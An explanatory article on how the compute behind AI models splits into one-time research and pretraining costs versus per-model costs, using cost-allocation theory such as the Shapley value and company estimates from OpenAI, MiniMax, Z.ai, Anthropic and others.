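# Sharing research and pretraining compute across many AI models

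## One-time costs, per-model costs and ways to divide them

Developing an AI model involves experiments to settle its design, a large general training run, and one or more shorter runs to fit it to a purpose. Much of this work also serves other models, so the costs fall into two kinds. A one-time cost is computation that developers do once and whose result any number of later models can use. A per-model cost is computation that they must repeat for each additional model. Both are usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Training Google's language model PaLM, released in 2022, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs.

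The distinction matters for bookkeeping, since a company that makes five models from one base may want to know what each one cost. It also matters for predicting when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Some prominent forecasts start from an estimate of how much computation such a system needs, and that estimate can grow tenfold or far more when the forecaster includes the work done before the final training run.

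### The stages behind a model

Developers start work on a model by running research experiments, mostly at small scale, to choose a training recipe, which covers the network's architecture, the data mixture, the settings of the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the network after each batch of examples) and the schedule. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) also counts synthetic data and models that are never released as research compute. It separates this research compute from the final training run, which produces the model a company releases, and counts a base model only once even if the company also releases a fine-tuned version.

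Pretraining comes next. The network learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents, and the result is a base model, in practice a large file of numbers. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more selective set of data, such as worked answers to questions or tasks with checkable solutions, and turns the base model into a derived model. A developer can also create a new model by distillation, training a student model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of a more capable teacher. Once a model is in use, every answer takes further computation.

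*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the graphics processor (GPU) hours spent on each stage of training Olmo 3, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. For the larger size, with 32 billion parameters, the shared base took 1,120,912 GPU-hours. The developers made two models from it. Instruct, which answers directly, took a further 7,128 GPU-hours, or 0.6% of the base's total. Think, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, took a further 96,561, or 8.6%.

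The split between one-time and per-model compute depends partly on how developers arrange their pipeline. Here, the shared base includes a round of fine-tuning on reasoning examples, which the team kept for both models because it also improved Instruct's mathematics and code. GPU-hours are also a rough measure of FLOP, since the chips that update the model were idle about three quarters of the time during Think's reinforcement learning, while other chips generated text. The figures cover only final runs, and experiments and failed runs took 82% of the project's GPU-hours.

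Pretraining also takes up most of the calendar time, though by a smaller margin. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the models, the first 32-billion-parameter Think model took about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, or $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Pretraining and its follow-up stages took about 47 of those days and post-training about nine. But the nine days include repeated runs at different settings, so part of that time was research.

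### Why the first model costs more than the next

A training recipe and a base model are both information, which any number of people can use at once without using it up. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, explains this property, called nonrivalry, through the work for which Romer shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics. Ideas such as the Pythagorean theorem are nonrival, while most goods are rival: an hour that a surgeon gives to one patient is not available to others. A firm that opens a second computer factory has to buy new machines and hire new workers, but it doesn't have to invent the computer again.

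Recipes, datasets, model files and a teacher's stored outputs are all nonrival in this sense, but chip time is not, because an hour that a GPU spends fine-tuning one model can't be spent on another. Running a model also takes chips, even if its file is easy to copy. According to a 2025 article by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, developers commonly train frontier models on tens of thousands of GPUs, while each running copy needs only a few dozen.

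If the one-time work costs *F* and each model adds *v*, then *n* models cost *F* + *nv* in total. The first model costs *F* + *v*, each later one costs *v*, and the average is *F*/*n* + *v*. For example, if *F* is 1,000 and *v* is 1, the first model costs 1,001 and each later one costs 1. The average is 501 for two models, 101 for ten and 2 for a thousand.

All of this assumes that later developers can use the result, so a "one-time" cost is one-time only within a group that shares it. Jones points out that patents can restrict the use of an idea and that people can forget one, as happened with Roman concrete. In AI, the more common obstacle is secrecy. If five companies each keep their recipes secret, each may have to run and pay for its own experiments.

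### How a compute-based forecast works

A compute-based forecast estimates when transformative AI will arrive by comparing two quantities: the computation needed to train it and the computation a developer could afford. Epoch AI described the method in a 2022 guide to its best-known example, the draft report on "biological anchors" that Ajeya Cotra released in 2020. The forecaster first estimates the compute requirement, which is the number of FLOP needed to train a transformative model with the methods of a fixed year, in this case 2020. The forecaster then projects how much computation a developer could afford in each later year, based on three trends: algorithmic progress (the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a given level of performance), the price of computation, and the willingness to spend. The forecast date is the year in which the affordable amount reaches the requirement.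 Because the requirement is very uncertain, Cotra used a probability distribution over it, which gives a probability for each year instead of one date. Her report has algorithms doubling in efficiency every two to three years, prices halving about every two and a half years, and spending doubling every two years after 2025. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every two and a half years, these rates together make the affordable amount grow tenfold in about two and a half years, until prices and spending reach the limits set in the report.

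Every factor of ten in the compute requirement moves the forecast date by about two and a half years, and the forecaster has to decide what to include in that requirement. Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation went into "training" it. Her median figure is about 10²⁸ FLOP if training means one person's life from birth to age 32, and about 10⁴¹ if it means everything nervous systems have done since the first neurons evolved. The gap of thirteen powers of ten comes largely from the choice of where training begins. The same problem arises on a smaller scale with a model built in a laboratory, where one can count the fine-tuning run alone, or add the base model, or add the experiments behind the recipe. Each count is accurate for what it covers, but only some can sensibly be compared with a projection of what a developer can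 afford.

### Marginal, stand-alone and average cost

An invented example shows how far the possible answers lie apart. A developer spends 900 units of computation on research, and the recipe that comes out of it serves five models. The developer trains two base models, A and B, for 100 units each. Four derived models come from A and one comes from B, and each derived model adds 1 unit. The total is

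900 + 100 + 100 + (5 × 1) = 1,105.

Working out what any one of the five models cost requires dividing the costs they share. Regulators of telephone, water and power companies have long faced the same problem, because one cable or reservoir serves many customers, and their terms also work well for AI models.

*Marginal cost* is the extra cost of producing a little more. For a developer who already has the recipe and the base, one more derived model costs 1. Jamison (2006), in *Cost Concepts for Utility Regulators*, distinguishes this from the incremental cost of an entire product, which is the company's total cost with the product minus its total cost without it. If a company makes two products for $1 million and could make one of them alone for $750,000, the incremental cost of the other is $250,000. For each model built on A, the marginal and incremental costs are both 1, since the total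 without that model would be 1,104. The only model built on B has a marginal cost of 1 only if we take base B as given. Its incremental cost is 101, because without it nobody would have needed base B and the total would have been 1,004.

*Stand-alone cost* is what it would cost to make one product and nothing else. A developer who wanted just one of the five models would have to pay for the research, one base model and one round of fine-tuning, for a total of 900 + 100 + 1 = 1,001. The stand-alone cost is the same for all five.

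*Average cost* is the total divided by the number of models, 1,105 / 5 = 221.

Marginal and stand-alone costs are useful for decisions, but neither can be used to amortize the total, which means dividing it among the models that benefit. Five marginal costs of 1 add up to 5 and leave 1,100 units unassigned. Five stand-alone costs add up to 5,005, because they count the research five times and base A four times. The average adds up to the total, but it doesn't reflect which model used what.

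Young, Okada and Hashimoto (1982), in *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development*, compared ways of dividing the cost of a shared water supply and set out two tests of fairness. No user or group of users should pay more than it would cost to serve them alone, or less than the cost that including them adds. If the shares add up to the total cost, a division that passes one test for every group also passes the other. In their illustration, three towns can build a joint system for $10.6 million. A split by population would charge the largest town $7.067 million, though it could supply itself for $6.5 million, so it would have good reason not to join.

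The average passes these tests in the five-model example. The four models on A are charged 884 units in total, less than the 1,004 a developer would spend making only those four. The average passes only because the research is so expensive. If the recipe had cost nothing, the total would be 205 and the average 41, so the four models on A would be charged 164 units for work that costs 104 without B. In this example, the average is unfair in Young and colleagues' sense whenever research costs less than 300 units.

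### The airport problem

Cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how groups can share what they produce or pay for together, offers a way to divide costs according to actual use. *Aircraft Landing Fees* (Littlechild and Thompson, 1977) works out such a division for runways. Large aircraft need longer runways than small ones, and a runway long enough for the largest plane accommodates all the others at no extra cost. The airport builds for the largest plane and must then decide how much each user should pay.

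Thomson (2014), in *Cost allocation and airport problems*, surveys the answers, and remarks that people who meet the problem for the first time often come up with the same one. Cut the runway into stretches, each ending where one more type of plane has all the length it needs. Divide the cost of each stretch equally among the planes that use it. Each plane then pays the sum of its shares. Suppose four planes need runways that would cost 2, 3, 6 and 7:

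- All four use the first stretch, which costs 2, so each pays 0.50.
- Three planes use the second stretch, which costs 1, and pay 0.33 each.
- Two planes use the third, which costs 3, and pay 1.50 each.
- Only the largest plane uses the last stretch, and it pays the whole cost of 1.

The four bills come to 0.50, 0.83, 2.33 and 3.33, which add up to 7 apart from rounding. In general, with *n* planes in order of need and *c*ᵢ the cost of the runway that plane *i* requires, plane *i* pays

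*c*₁/*n* + (*c*₂ − *c*₁)/(*n* − 1) + … + (*c*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ₋₁)/(*n* − *i* + 1).

The Shapley value, a general rule for dividing joint costs, gives the same amounts. Suppose the planes arrive one at a time, in random order, and each pays for whatever extra runway it needs on arrival. A plane's share is its average payment over every possible order. The two methods agree because the first plane to need a stretch of runway pays for all of it, and every plane that needs that stretch is equally likely to be first.

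### From a runway to a family tree

A runway is a single line, but a family of models branches. *The Shapley value for airport and irrigation games* (Márkus, Pintér and Radványi, 2026) covers the branching case, in which farms draw water from a ditch that forks. As with the runway, the users of each section split its cost equally, so each farm pays a share of every section between itself and the headgate. For models, research is the section at the headgate, which every model uses. The base models are the forks, and each derived model is at the end of its own short channel. According to the paper, the Shapley shares in such a tree are always in the core, which means that no group of users pays more than it would cost to serve that group alone. Charging every model the average cost does not guarantee this.

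In the five-model example, all five models share the research, four share base A, and one has base B to itself:

- each model on A: 900/5 + 100/4 + 1 = 180 + 25 + 1 = **206**
- the model on B: 900/5 + 100/1 + 1 = 180 + 100 + 1 = **281**

The shares add up to the total cost, 4 × 206 + 281 = 1,105. Averaging over random arrival orders gives the same shares. The model on B comes first in one order out of five, and then it costs 1,001. In the other four, the research is already done but base B is not, so the model costs 101. Its average cost is (1,001 + 4 × 101)/5 = 281.

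| Measure | Each model on A | The model on B |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal cost, with the base already trained | 1 | 1 |
| Incremental cost, total with the model minus total without it | 1 | 101 |
| Shapley share | 206 | 281 |
| Average cost | 221 | 221 |
| Stand-alone cost | 1,001 | 1,001 |

Comparing the average with the Shapley shares shows which models subsidize others. At the average of 221 units, each of the four models on A covers 15 units of the cost of base B, which it never used. Their combined 60 units is the amount by which the average undercharges the model on B.

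Applied to the Olmo 3 figures, the same rule assigns Instruct and Think half of the 32-billion-parameter base each, or 560,456 GPU-hours, plus their own post-training. The totals are 567,584 GPU-hours for Instruct and 657,017 for Think. Think's marginal cost is more than thirteen times Instruct's, but its Shapley share is only 16% larger because the base makes up most of both totals.

One weakness of the Shapley value is that the shares depend on how many models eventually use the result, which nobody knows when the first one comes out. If a fifth model appears on base A, the share of each model on A drops from 206 to 171, and the share of the model on B drops from 281 to 251, although the original five models haven't changed. Another weakness is that equal division within a section may not be appropriate, for example when two companies use the same recipe, one for a minor product and the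 other for its main business. Thomson describes weighted versions of the rule for such cases, but somebody has to choose the weights.

Quite different rules can also pass the same tests of fairness. In Thomson's runway example, making the payments as equal as the tests allow results in charges of 1.5, 1.5, 2 and 2 for the four planes, while equalizing what each plane saves by sharing results in charges of 0, 0, 3 and 4. Another rule fixes an order of arrival and has each user pay for whatever is still missing when it arrives. If one of the models on A arrives first among the five models, this rule assigns 1,001 units to that model, 1 to each later model on A, and 101 to the model on B. Young and colleagues concluded from their own comparison that no single method is best, and that the choice should depend on the context and on how reliable the cost and demand information is.

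The more serious limitation for forecasting is that a sharing rule divides a total cost but doesn't determine what anyone has to spend. Jamison similarly distinguishes accountants, who assign past spending to products in a way that seems reasonable, from economists, who look ahead and ask which costs a decision would cause. A developer considering a sixth model cannot recover the 900 units spent on research, whatever share of them the books assign to the other five.

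Dividing the costs also does not make a training run smaller. Each model built on base A is assigned 25 of the base's 100 units, but a 25-unit run would not have produced base A. Whoever trains it needs the chips and money for all 100 units, however many models are later built on it, and the same is true of base B. Research is more flexible because many developers can spread the experiments over many years, but someone has to run them before the recipe exists. A developer needs 101 units to get a first model with the recipe and 1,001 without it. At the growth rates in Cotra's report, that difference corresponds to about two and a half years. The Shapley share of 206 units would not be enough for a developer starting from nothing to produce a working model.

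## How much compute goes to research rather than final training runs

In the five-model example, research took 900 of 1,105 units, or about four fifths. Companies rarely publish such a split, but the few existing estimates are not far from that share. In March 2026, Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, compared OpenAI with two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. They took each company's spending on research and development (R&D) compute, which covers everything except serving customers, subtracted the estimated spending on final training runs of released models, and counted the rest as research.

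| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final runs | Cost of final runs | Research per $1 of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $9.40 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $3.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $7.10 |

### Where the figures come from

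MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. OpenAI has not published comparable accounts. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 spending from press reports of documents the company showed investors that September, so the last quarter was a projection. According to those reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on serving its models, plus $1 billion of research compute that it "amortized" over several years. Epoch AI guessed that the period was two years, which makes the research spending $2 billion and the R&D total $5 billion.

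Companies usually train a model some months before they release it, so Denain and Wu compared each company's spending with the models it released one quarter later. For MiniMax, they compared spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with models released during 2025.

The next step was to put a price on each run. Outsiders can often estimate how many FLOP a run took, and Denain and Wu converted this to dollars with a formula:

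cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour.

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves in practice. The assumed range for pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning is 15% to 35%, on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second that rent for $1.50 to $3 an hour. At 25% utilization, such a chip performs about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP an hour. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP then needs about 1.12 million GPU-hours, which cost $2.2 million at $2 each. The cost rises to $5.6 million at 15% utilization and $3 an hour, and falls to $1.2 million at 35% utilization and $1.50 an hour.

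Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, costs more per FLOP because the chips spend much of their time generating text, which uses them less efficiently. Denain and Wu give a utilization of 5% to 20% for this stage in their main text, but 1% to 10% in their appendix. The geometric mean of the second range is about a third of that of the first, so the choice of range changes the estimated cost about threefold.

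They combined these uncertainties with a Monte Carlo simulation of 50,000 repetitions, each of which picks random values for the uncertain quantities and calculates the result. Each repetition uses the same utilization and price for all the models, because they reasoned that market conditions affect every training run alike. Errors for different models therefore add up instead of canceling out, which keeps the error bars wide.

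Counting a base model only once also affects the result. Suppose a base takes 100 units of compute and three models built on it add 1 unit each. The final runs total 103 units, but counting the full base for each derived model would raise that to 303 and leave much less for research. To apply the rule to OpenAI, Epoch AI had to guess how much compute the derived models added. It assumed 1% to 30% of the base model's compute for OpenAI's early reasoning models, and 1% to 100% for other updates of GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024.

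### How firm the estimates are

OpenAI's share depends heavily on one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated that training it took 40,000 to 100,000 GPUs running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. The middle of each range gives a cost of about $390 million, roughly four fifths of the total for all of OpenAI's final runs. If OpenAI had released GPT-4.5 after March 2025, the method would have left it out and the share would have dropped to about 2%. But even the highest values in all three ranges give about $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the R&D total. The guess about amortization matters less. Final runs took 12% of the total if OpenAI spent $1 billion on research compute instead of $2 billion, and 8% if it spent $3 billion.

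For MiniMax, the main uncertainty is the training cost of Hailuo 02, a video generator. Denain and Wu estimated it at $18 million, with a 90% interval from $5 million to $51 million. They considered this plausible because Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue in 2025, and companies tend to spend more on training their most commercially important models. Without the Hailuo models, the share of MiniMax's R&D compute that went to final training runs falls from 22.6% to 12.2%, with an interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. The 12.2% is a lower bound because the calculation removes Hailuo's final runs but keeps the research behind them in the total. If Hailuo's share of R&D compute matched its share of revenue, final runs would account for about 18% of the R&D compute for MiniMax's other models.

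The totals are also uncertain. In a separate breakdown of company spending, Epoch AI lists $142 million of R&D compute for MiniMax in the first nine months of 2025, slightly more than Denain and Wu's total for a full year that includes those months. If the nine-month figure is right, MiniMax's share is too high. It would be about 17% if the company spent at the same rate in the other three months of that year. Z.ai's share may also be too high, because its $216 million total covers fees to outside providers but not the cost of Z.ai's own hardware.

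All these shares are in dollars, whereas compute-based forecasts count FLOP. Denain and Wu point out that research tends to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between experiments. A dollar of research therefore buys fewer FLOP. If final runs take a share *s* of spending, and research achieves a fraction *r* of their utilization, then the final runs' share of FLOP is

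*s* / (*s* + *r*(1 − *s*)).

Denain and Wu don't estimate *r*. If it is one half, final runs' share of the FLOP rises to 18% at OpenAI, 37% at MiniMax and 22% at Z.ai. For final runs to make up most of the FLOP, *r* would have to be below 0.11 at OpenAI, 0.29 at MiniMax and 0.14 at Z.ai. The MiniMax threshold corresponds to about 7% utilization for research if final runs achieved 25%. The conclusion that research takes more than half of the FLOP is therefore safer for OpenAI and Z.ai than for MiniMax.

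Three companies are a small sample, and Denain and Wu picked them because the data existed. The Olmo 3 developers logged their GPU-hours, so their split didn't have to be inferred from prices and FLOP. Final runs took 18% of the total, which is within the range of the three companies. The evidence supports the view that research usually takes more compute than final runs, but it is too weak to establish a ratio for other companies or years.

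### Whether followers need less research

A company behind the frontier can learn from the companies ahead of it by reading papers, picking up rumors, studying how a competitor's model behaves or training on its outputs. Knowing that something is possible also helps it decide where to look. If this saves many experiments, followers should spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs than leaders do. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic has accused MiniMax of distilling its Claude models on a large scale. Z.ai does not clearly fit, since its 12.3% is close to OpenAI's 9.6%. Denain and Wu concluded that the evidence is too weak to settle the question, and the gap between MiniMax's share and the other two could come entirely from Hailuo.

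Some developers have imitated leading models quickly. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers built their own within months, some with several times less training compute. Even so, the article gives reasons to doubt that imitation can make up for a tenfold difference in compute. Followers still need time to find out what works and then train a model, and the leaders make further progress in the meantime. Leaders also get ideas from followers, especially when followers publish their models.

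The ratio of final runs to R&D is only an indirect test of how much research a follower saves by copying a leader. Suppose a leader spends 900 units on research and 100 on a final run. A year later, a follower matches the result with 90 units of research and a final run of 10, because the methods it copied are more efficient. Final runs take 10% of the total for both, although the follower spent 90% less on research. A better test would compare what each company spent on research to reach the same level of performance.

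The absolute amounts do not settle the question either. OpenAI spent about 40 times as much on research as MiniMax and about 24 times as much as Z.ai, but it was also trying to build more capable models. The companies' different businesses could also matter, since a company with a popular video product has reasons to train large models regardless of its distance from the frontier.

### Amortized hardware is a different cost

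Estimates of training costs often use "amortized" in another sense. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) spreads the purchase price of chips over their working life and counts only the share a training run uses as part of that run's cost. If a chip costs $30,000 and lasts four years, or about 35,000 hours, each hour costs about $0.86. A run on 10,000 chips for 90 days uses 21.6 million chip-hours, so its share is about $18.5 million, even though the chips cost $300 million to buy.

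The $18.5 million is still a per-model cost, because chip time used for one run can't be used for another, and a second run of the same size would need another 21.6 million chip-hours. Estimates based on rental prices, such as Denain and Wu's, already include part of the price of the hardware, because the owner has to recover it from customers. They don't include any of the cost of the research behind the training recipe.

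The amortization in OpenAI's $1 billion of research compute spreads the spending over several accounting years, without assigning any of it to particular models.

### Company spending in 2026

The newest company figures are much larger but less detailed about how R&D compute breaks down. Anthropic published its filing for a stock market listing in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), the company's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reported that less than a third of the 2026 amount went to serving customers. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* put third-quarter spending at nearly $10 billion, more than in the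 previous two quarters together.

The filing also provides a check on earlier estimates. Epoch AI had used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2025, with $4.1 billion going to R&D and $2.7 billion to serving customers. The actual figure for compute and infrastructure was $7.33 billion, according to Kanchwala in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan*. Epoch AI's total was only about 7% too low, which makes its OpenAI estimate, based on similar sources, somewhat more credible.

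According to Epoch AI, R&D took about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025, 79% of MiniMax's in the first nine months of that year, and 95% of Z.ai's in the first six. MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese companies, had far less revenue than Anthropic and so fewer customers to serve. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and serving customers in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). It has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as the year before.

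None of these totals separates experiments from final runs, but a rough calculation is possible for Anthropic. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December 2026 by the company's chief science officer, records how well its pretrained models predict text. A forum user noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) that, according to Kaplan's post, the company's frontier models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and added that an Anthropic researcher had confirmed that this includes post-training. Another user replied that the statement concerned most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest ones may have used more.

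At 25% utilization and $2 per GPU-hour, Denain and Wu's formula gives a cost of about $225 million for 10²⁶ FLOP. Anthropic spent more than half of its $8.945 billion on R&D, or at least $4.5 billion in six months. Ten runs of that size would account for half of this. If much of the training was reinforcement learning and average utilization was only 10%, each run would cost about $560 million and four would be enough. Anthropic also uses chips other than GPUs, whose prices may differ. Research probably still took the larger part in 2026, but this calculation can't give a share comparable to the three in Denain and Wu's article.

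### Compute for AI agents that do research

Developers now also use AI agents to write code and run experiments. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposed regular reporting on how AI developers allocate their compute and included the company's own figures. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research and development used about 12% of its AI R&D compute from July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate covers only about a week, so it reveals little about the trend.

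Agents also complicate the usual division of compute into training and inference (running finished models). An agent developing a new training recipe is a finished model generating text, so its compute counts as inference. But when the result is a better recipe, that inference doesn't need to be repeated and belongs with research.

Better agents may also make experiments more valuable. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

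labor^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45,

where labor includes the work of both people and AI. Doubling labor alone makes progress about 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both inputs makes it twice as fast. Researchers with more help produce more ideas worth testing, and they need compute to test them. Tadepalli argues that this gives Anthropic a strong incentive to expand R&D compute in proportion to the help its researchers get from AI. Whether final runs then take a smaller share depends on how quickly companies increase the size of those runs as well.

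Better data would require companies to disclose more. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they use their compute and that outside auditors verify the reports. Its example divides compute into AI R&D, safety research and inference for customers. Experiments and final training runs would both fall under AI R&D, so the reports would need a finer breakdown to show how much compute goes to research that later models can reuse.

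## Reusing an architecture or training recipe

Researchers who have found a good training recipe can apply it to a new model without passing on any weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The new model starts from random weights and goes through a full training run. Researchers avoid repeating the experiments that led to the recipe, and a better recipe can also reduce the compute needed for the run itself.

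### The search for the Evolved Transformer

An argument over how to account for such experiments began in 2019. In a neural architecture search, a program generates many network designs, trains each one briefly and builds new candidates from the best. Google researchers had used this method to improve the Transformer, the 2017 design behind most language models, and called the result the Evolved Transformer.

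*Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) estimated that the architecture search emitted 626,155 pounds (284 metric tons) of CO₂ equivalent, about as much as five cars emit over their lifetimes, including fuel. Its estimate for training one large Transformer was 192 pounds. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez et al., 2021), written by a group that included the people who ran the search, put the search's emissions at 3.2 metric tons, 88 times less.

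Most of the difference comes from one misunderstanding. The search ran for 979 million training steps on a small stand-in task, but Strubell and colleagues multiplied these steps by the time one step takes for the large Transformer on eight GPUs. The stand-in task used a smaller Transformer, which reduced the compute per step by a factor of 2.3, and batches an eighth of the size. Correcting for both divides the estimate by about 18.7 and leaves 15.2 tons. Google's own chips and data center account for the remaining factor of about five.

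Both papers give about 32,600 hours for the search on Google's TPU chips. Strubell and colleagues priced that time at $44,000 to $147,000. Their only error was in converting it to GPU time, which made their emissions estimate and their GPU price of $0.9 million to $3.2 million wrong. Patterson and colleagues knew the actual settings, so their figure is better.

Patterson and colleagues also objected to counting the search's emissions as part of training each model. Strubell and colleagues had listed the search in a table under "Training one model", and the popular press took its emissions for those of a single model. Patterson and colleagues replied that developers run a search once for each combination of problem and set of candidate designs. They compared it to designing an LED bulb with simulations on a supercomputer, where it would be a mistake to add the simulations' total emissions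 to every bulb. Google found the Evolved Transformer by searching on a translation task, then used it for a chatbot, Meena, without searching again.

The search took 2.91 × 10²¹ FLOP, and whether it saved compute overall depends on the size of the models that used it. Training a translation model took 1.03 × 10¹⁹ FLOP with the Evolved Transformer and 1.61 × 10¹⁹ with a Transformer of similar accuracy, so it would take about 500 such models to save as much compute as the search used. But training Meena took 1.12 × 10²³ FLOP, and the search used only 2.6% as much.

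Patterson and colleagues estimated that the new design saved 48.5 tons of emissions on Meena alone, 15 times what the search had emitted. This estimate may be too high, because it implies that the old design would have needed about 50% more energy than the new one. On translation, the new design used 25% less energy than the old one, which means the old one needed only a third more. At that rate, the saving on Meena would be 32 tons, or ten times the search's emissions.

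The search counts toward the cost of the first model with the new design, but not toward the marginal cost of later ones.

Strubell and colleagues also had firmer evidence of how much compute research takes, from the logs of their own model for analyzing sentence grammar. Training the model once took 120 GPU-hours. Developing it took 239,942 GPU-hours, about 2,000 times as much, across 4,789 training jobs over 172 days.

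### Tuning a small model for a large one

A recipe also includes settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which controls how far the network's weights move at each step. Trying hundreds of values on a very large model would take too much compute. Developers can try them on a small model, but the best values usually change with the model's size. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) introduced a way to keep the best values stable as the model grows.

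For example, the sum of *n* random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1 typically has a size of about √*n*. Suppose a network multiplies this sum by a setting *c* and works best when the result has a size of about 1. The best *c* is then 0.1 for *n* = 100 and 0.01 for *n* = 10,000, so copying it from the small case to the large one gives a value ten times too high. But if we write *c* = *α*/√*n* and tune *α* instead, the best *α* is 1 in both cases.

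The method does something similar for a whole network. It scales the starting values and learning rate of each layer according to the network's width, so that every layer changes by about the same amount per step at any width. In a test on small image classifiers, the best learning rate under the usual scaling shifted roughly tenfold as the width grew from 256 to 8,192. Under the new scaling it stayed the same. The procedure has three steps:

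1. Set up the large model with the new scaling rules.
2. Tune a smaller version of it.
3. Copy the settings to the large model.

The largest test used a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, with 6.7 billion parameters. The small stand-in had 40 million. The researchers trained it 467 times with random settings, 350 times on 4 billion tokens (fragments of text) and 117 times on 16 billion. The large model then trained once, on 300 billion tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the ratio of tuning to training was

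40 million × (350 × 4 billion + 117 × 16 billion) / (6.7 billion × 300 billion) ≈ 0.065,

or about 7% in the paper's rounding. Trying just one extra setting on the full-size model would have cost 100%.

The resulting model did better than the published GPT-3 of the same size and about as well as one twice as large. It is unclear how much of this came from tuning. The researchers retrained the original for comparison but mistakenly gave it a different attention mechanism (the part of the network that relates words to each other), and the new model also ran at higher numerical precision. Neither problem affects the 7% figure.

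Tuning for BERT, an earlier Google language model, took relatively more compute. The researchers tried 256 combinations of settings on a model with 13 million parameters, which took about as much compute as pretraining BERT-large once. They used the resulting settings for both BERT-large and the smaller BERT-base, so the tuning compute can be divided between the two models.

Tuning takes the same amount of compute however large the final model is, so its share of the total shrinks as models grow. For a model with ten times the parameters of the 6.7-billion-parameter version and ten times the training data, the same 467 runs would use about 0.07% as much compute as the final run, if the settings still worked at that size.

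### OpenAI Five and Rerun

Few developers have trained a large model once while still working out the recipe and again with the finished recipe. OpenAI did this in 2019 with OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2 that April.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a main run that began in June 2018 and lasted ten months. During that time the team changed the network, the training process and the parts of the game the system could handle, while the game's publisher released new versions. To avoid starting over, the team transferred the trained weights into each altered network. They called this surgery and did it more than twenty times. The run took 770 ± 50 petaFLOP/s-days, or about 6.7 × 10²² FLOP, where one petaFLOP/s-day is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a day.

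The team then trained a second system, Rerun, from scratch with the final code and settings. Rerun took 150 petaFLOP/s-days, about a fifth as much compute as OpenAI Five, and won more than 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five. It was still improving when the team stopped training.

Rerun inherited no weights, so its compute savings came entirely from what the team had learned. Berner and colleagues point out that they could not have trained Rerun first, because the original run had taught them how to build the final version. In terms of the five-model example, the first system took at least 770 petaflop/s-days of compute and the next one took 150.

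The difference of 620 petaFLOP/s-days is only a rough measure of the research behind the recipe. It leaves out separate experiments, which would raise the total, but the original run also produced a champion-level player, so not all of its compute went into research. Without surgery, the research could have used far more compute, since twenty fresh runs the size of Rerun would have taken 3,000 petaFLOP/s-days.

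### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

People often mistake the cost of applying a recipe for the cost of developing a model. A well-known example is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s. Pretraining took 2.664 million of these, extending the length of text the model can handle took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the training cost was $5.576 million.

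The report states that this covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments "on architectures, algorithms, or data". Much of that work went into the previous model, DeepSeek-V2, which the company had used to test two main parts of the architecture. One reduces the memory needed to run the model. The other, a mixture of experts, uses only 37 billion of DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters for each token.

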